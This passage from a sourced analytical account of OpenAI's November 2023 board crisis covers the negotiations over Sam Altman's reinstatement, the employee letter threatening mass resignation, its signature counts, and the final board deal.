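By Saturday night the executives had gone from reassuring staff to predicting Altman's return. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back, Oreskovic reported, citing The Information. Kwon had some grounds for optimism because the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, according to The Verge, although it also reported that they then wavered and missed the 5 p.m. deadline. Kwon was presumably also trying to stop people from resigning overnight. But once staff had heard that Altman was likely to return, they were bound to take any other outcome as a broken promise by the board.

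On Sunday, Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing the directors to resign and bring Altman back, according to Bloomberg reporting in Time. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) names the same three, but both articles carry Bloomberg's reporting and credit the names to one unidentified person, so they don't independently confirm each other. Nadella led the talks between the factions, and investors were also pushing for Altman's return. Altman and Brockman came to the office, where Altman posted a photograph of himself in a guest badge. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo took part from home.

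By then the directors were open to having Altman back, but they wanted new board members who could control him. Both sides accepted Taylor. Altman's camp proposed others, including Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, who founded the software company VMware, but the two sides could not agree on a full list. They also argued about whether Altman should regain his board seat and whether a law firm should review his leadership.

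Altman also wanted the board to issue a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. During the negotiations he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting directors' views while lobbying to remove one of them, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the firing. They refused to absolve him, and a person close to the talks told Bloomberg that giving in could expose them legally. They had already heard that they might be breaking the law by staying on the board, so they had reason to fear legal trouble either way.

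The executives demanded that the directors resign immediately, but this did not address the directors' main concern, which was who would oversee Altman afterwards. If the directors had resigned on Altman's terms, they would have fired a chief executive for resisting oversight and then left him with a board more to his liking. The executives could fairly reply that there might soon be no company left to oversee. But on Tuesday Altman agreed to return with an investigation and without his board seat, terms his side had refused on Sunday, so the directors' obstinacy served a purpose, though it also did harm.

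### Makanju, Wong and the claim of unanimity

Late on Monday, after most employees had signed the letter, Makanju sent staff another memo. Management was in touch with Altman, Shear and the board, she wrote, but "they are not prepared to give us a final response this evening". The parties were discussing "mutually acceptable options" and would speak again in the morning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in 'Intense Discussions' to Quell Potential Staff Mutiny* (2023) quotes her description of the talks in its headline.

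In her memo, Makanju asked an anxious workforce to wait one more night. Her tone was far more conciliatory than the executives' on Friday, and she presented management as a go-between, although the executives had been demanding the board's resignation for three days. She told staff there was a plan but did not describe it. The memo shows that she spoke for management, but it is weak evidence that she negotiated with the directors herself. The Bloomberg reports on Sunday's talks do not name her among the executives pressing the board, and the Times names only Kwon among those at the Friday meeting.

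Even less is known about Wong's part. Her job covered the press and internal messages, so she may well have worked on the memos, but the reporters who obtained them credit them to Lightcap, Kwon and Makanju. In December 2023 the company said that the senior leadership team had "unanimously" asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation. The statement probably passed through Wong's department, but The Star attributes it only to a company spokesperson. It also covers Wong if she counted as part of the senior leadership team, but the article does not list the team's members.

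The spokesperson also said that this support "underscores that he is an effective CEO", but the support does not prove it. Some senior executives had brought complaints about Altman to the board before the firing, according to the same article, and employees had been wary of doing so because they feared repercussions if he found out. Like Murati, some of those executives may have wanted him back mainly because they feared the company would collapse.

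## The employee letter threatening mass resignation

By Sunday night the directors had let several deadlines pass, and the executives had still not quit. The letter of 20 November was a more serious threat because most of the company had signed it and Microsoft had just offered the signatories jobs. OpenAI's lawyers later put the letter in evidence at the Oakland trial as exhibit DX-1046.

### What the letter said

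Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the employees' letter. The employees accused the directors of jeopardising OpenAI's work through "the process" by which they fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said this conduct showed that the directors were not competent to oversee the company. They did not claim in the letter that Altman had been honest with the board, so even someone who distrusted him could have signed it.

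The middle of the letter gives the executives' side of the talks. According to this account, they "carefully listened" to the directors, tried to cooperate "on all grounds", and asked many times for specific facts but received no written evidence. They then suggested that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board. The account omits the executives' demand on Friday that the directors resign that same night. Whoever wrote the passage presumably heard about the talks from the executives.

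The letter's complaint about evidence was strong. Written evidence existed in Sutskever's memo, but most employees had no way of knowing that. Sutskever signed the letter anyway, as did Murati, who had supplied most of the memo's screenshots.

The letter also accuses the directors of "negotiating in bad faith" but gives no example. The writers may have meant the directors' search for another interim chief executive. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the directors pursued this search during the talks on Altman's return, in case those talks failed. That seems a weak basis for the charge, since Altman had a fallback too, after Nadella suggested on Saturday that he join Microsoft.

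The letter's strangest complaint is that the directors "again replaced interim CEO Mira Murati against the best interests of the company". Murati, whose name was first on the list of signatories, had told the directors on Saturday that she could not stay in the post. Employees could reasonably object to Shear, an outsider whom hardly anyone at OpenAI had asked for, but the letter implies that the board had pushed out a willing chief executive.

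After repeating the "would be" version of Toner's remark about destroying the company, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary". Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently", unless the board met their demands. They wanted all current directors to resign, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd, a former congressman, had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The letter set no date for leaving, and the word "may" left every signatory free to stay.

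### Drafting and signatures

It is unclear who wrote the letter. The final version mentions both Murati's replacement and the Microsoft subsidiary, so someone finished it after Nadella's announcement just before midnight on Sunday. There was probably an earlier draft. In the texts that Field reported, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. If the timestamps are in UTC, as seems likely, this exchange came before Nadella's announcement. Murati answered that sending it "wouldn't matter". She wrote that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build).

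The texts show that Altman knew about the letter beforehand and discussed with Murati when to use it, so it was not purely a staff initiative that surprised the leadership. They don't show that he wrote it or organised the signatures.

VentureBeat reported that news of the letter broke before 6 a.m. on Monday, when it had about 505 signatures. It described the letter as signed by twelve high-ranking employees with the support of the rest. Staff had gathered the names overnight, reportedly in a shared document that crashed under the load. Field and Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's meltdown*, both reported that Murati was the first signatory, though the first person listed may not have been the first to sign.

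Sun Journal names Lightcap and Kwon among the signatories as well. The Star's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) confirms that Lightcap signed but does not mention Kwon. Neither article mentions Makanju or Wong. They probably signed, since nearly everyone did, but that is an inference from the totals.

The reported signature totals differ mainly because people counted at different hours. Silicon Republic described a published copy with 599 names, and VentureBeat reported 700 by Monday afternoon. The New York Times reconstruction puts the number above 700 that morning, which is probably a few hours too early. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

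Lower figures still circulated after that. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave "at least 725" on Tuesday. Some accounts give 745, which is probably another count from just before the last signatures came in. Field's "more than 750" could include a few late signers or be 747 rounded up.

### Sutskever changes sides

On Sunday night Sutskever had still not changed his position. He was among about a dozen people at Shear's first staff meeting. Brockman's wife, Anna, tugged at his arm in the lobby, in tears, and urged him to reconsider, but he did not respond. By early Monday he had signed the employee letter demanding his own resignation, and he wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

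Sutskever said at the trial that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He had also said in his deposition that he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity. The Irish Times reported that staff had been pressing him harder and harder to switch. All of this could be true without his having changed his mind about Altman's honesty. He did not withdraw the memo's accusations in his post.

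Murati thought Sutskever's signature on the letter would settle the matter. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She replied that it seemed so, because "Ilya signed our petition". But D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still held three of the four votes, and they held out for almost two more days. Losing Sutskever still hurt them, because he was the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI. Only three outsiders, who would not explain themselves, were left to make the board's case to the staff.

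### Why people signed

Much of the anger predated Microsoft's job offers. On Saturday, dozens of employees answered Altman's posts with coloured hearts. When Shear called a meeting on Sunday night, nearly all the staff stayed away, and employees filled the company's Slack channel with middle-finger emojis. If a draft of the letter existed by then, the Microsoft offer cannot explain why people started writing it.

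Safety and research staff joined the revolt along with OpenAI's commercial side. Sun Journal lists the head of safety, Lilian Weng, among the signatories and reports that Jan Leike, a senior researcher, publicly called on the board to resign. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that "this is not a civil war" and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

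But the employees also had a lot of money at stake. The Information reported that the tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, was in its final stages and could have closed within a month. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares expected the offer to fail or go ahead at a lower price. By Saturday night, with staff working to bring Altman back, the offer looked safe again. Anyone hoping to sell could see that the sale depended on his return.

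Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises what current and former employees later told Business Insider. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, with equity worth about $2 million over four years. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. Some said they had felt pressure to sign, and a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but they are a handful of anonymous people who spoke after the threat had worked, when they risked nothing by calling it a bluff, so we can't tell how many colleagues felt the same way.

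The way the letter circulated must have added to the pressure to sign. An employee who opened it on Monday morning would have seen the names of the chief operating officer, the chief scientist and the person who had been interim chief executive two days earlier. The list was also leaking to the press, so it would soon be obvious who had not signed. Some employees had already been afraid to complain about Altman in case he found out, and by Monday there was a fair chance that he would be their boss again, which gave them a reason to sign whatever they thought of him. There is much less evidence that anyone threatened people who refused. It was evidently possible to refuse, since a leaked copy with 702 names lacked around ten people who worked on or close to Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling far more capable AI. Some of them may just have been slow to get into the document.

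Resigning without another job lined up was especially risky for employees on work visas. Someone on an H-1B visa who quits generally has sixty days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Staying was also risky, because the company might collapse. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to staff whose visas were in danger. A promise of work at Microsoft also made the letter easier to sign for visa holders who believed it.

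The signatures are good evidence that hardly anyone at OpenAI wanted the board to win, but much weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Their motives are hard to separate, because the unexplained firing both angered them and put their shares at risk. Even an employee who signed for the money wanted Altman back. The letter can't establish that 747 people had considered the board's reasons and rejected them, since almost none of them had seen any.

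### Whether they would have left

Microsoft's public commitment was narrower than the letter implied. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team, and that Microsoft looked forward to working with Shear. The employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. According to Sohail, Microsoft had agreed to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the OpenAI equity they would lose.

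The main reason to doubt the threat is that the tender offer gave employees a motive to demand Altman's return and an equally good motive not to join Microsoft, where their OpenAI shares would have been worth little or nothing to them. One current employee told Business Insider that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. Altman's message on his return, published by OpenAI, is consistent with that reluctance. He thanked Microsoft for being ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", and said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

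The directors seem to have had similar doubts. At the end of Monday, when 747 people had signed the letter, they were still prepared to test whether employees would really quit, according to a person The Irish Times described as having direct knowledge of the negotiations.

Testing the employees' threat would have been reckless. A threat like this can start as a bluff and still come true, because each departure makes the remaining shares worth less and gives the next person less reason to stay. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, had resigned on Friday and were already heading for Microsoft. OpenAI could have survived losing many of the 747 employees who signed the letter, but probably not the few dozen researchers who knew how to build its best models, and they had the most offers. My guess is that a mass move to Microsoft was unlikely, but that a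 crippling loss of researchers was quite likely if the board had held on for another week or two.

Investors were pressing the board at the same time. Microsoft stood to benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft, but its offer would have left OpenAI's other backers "holding the bag", as another article in Fortune (2023) put it. Thrive led an effort to bring Altman back. Some investors were exploring legal action, and one person at a venture fund told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that it could begin the next day. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that others considered writing their stakes down to zero, apparently to pressure the directors. The staff were a greater threat to the directors, who could fight a lawsuit but could not run OpenAI without researchers.

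The letter left the board without an alternative to Altman. On Sunday the directors could still hope that Shear would calm things down and keep the company going. His plan for his first thirty days included an independent investigator, roughly what a cautious employee might have asked for. By Monday evening almost nobody was willing to wait for it. Murati's prediction that the letter "wouldn't matter" was wrong, although the letter did not make the directors accept its terms.

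### The final deal

D'Angelo and Altman spoke on Tuesday, and D'Angelo suggested Summers as a director. Summers talked to both of them and to Nadella, and wanted to be sure that he could act as a broker. According to the New York Times reconstruction, his arrival persuaded Altman to give up his demand for a board seat and accept an investigation. The result differed from the letter's demands in several ways:

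| The letter's demand | The deal |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Summers joined |
| Altman reinstated | He returned as chief executive, without a board seat and subject to an investigation |
| Brockman reinstated | He returned as president, without a board seat |

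The executives got what they most wanted. Altman returned, the staff stayed, and the tender offer could go ahead. Two of the three outside directors who had refused to explain the firing left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, which the letter had not asked for.

In return, Altman's side accepted outside scrutiny of his conduct and a board on which he had no vote. The executives also had to drop their demand that every director resign, and none of them joined the board. But Altman had a say in choosing the new directors. The letter had proposed Taylor, and Altman liked D'Angelo's suggestion of Summers. GeekWire describes a text thread from that month in which Altman, Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed candidates, and Scott gave Diane Greene a "strong, strong no".

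The clearest concession was that D'Angelo kept his seat. At 4:30 on Monday morning, a frightened employee had called him to say the company would collapse unless he resigned within thirty minutes. He hung up, and two days later he was the only one of the four directors still on the board.
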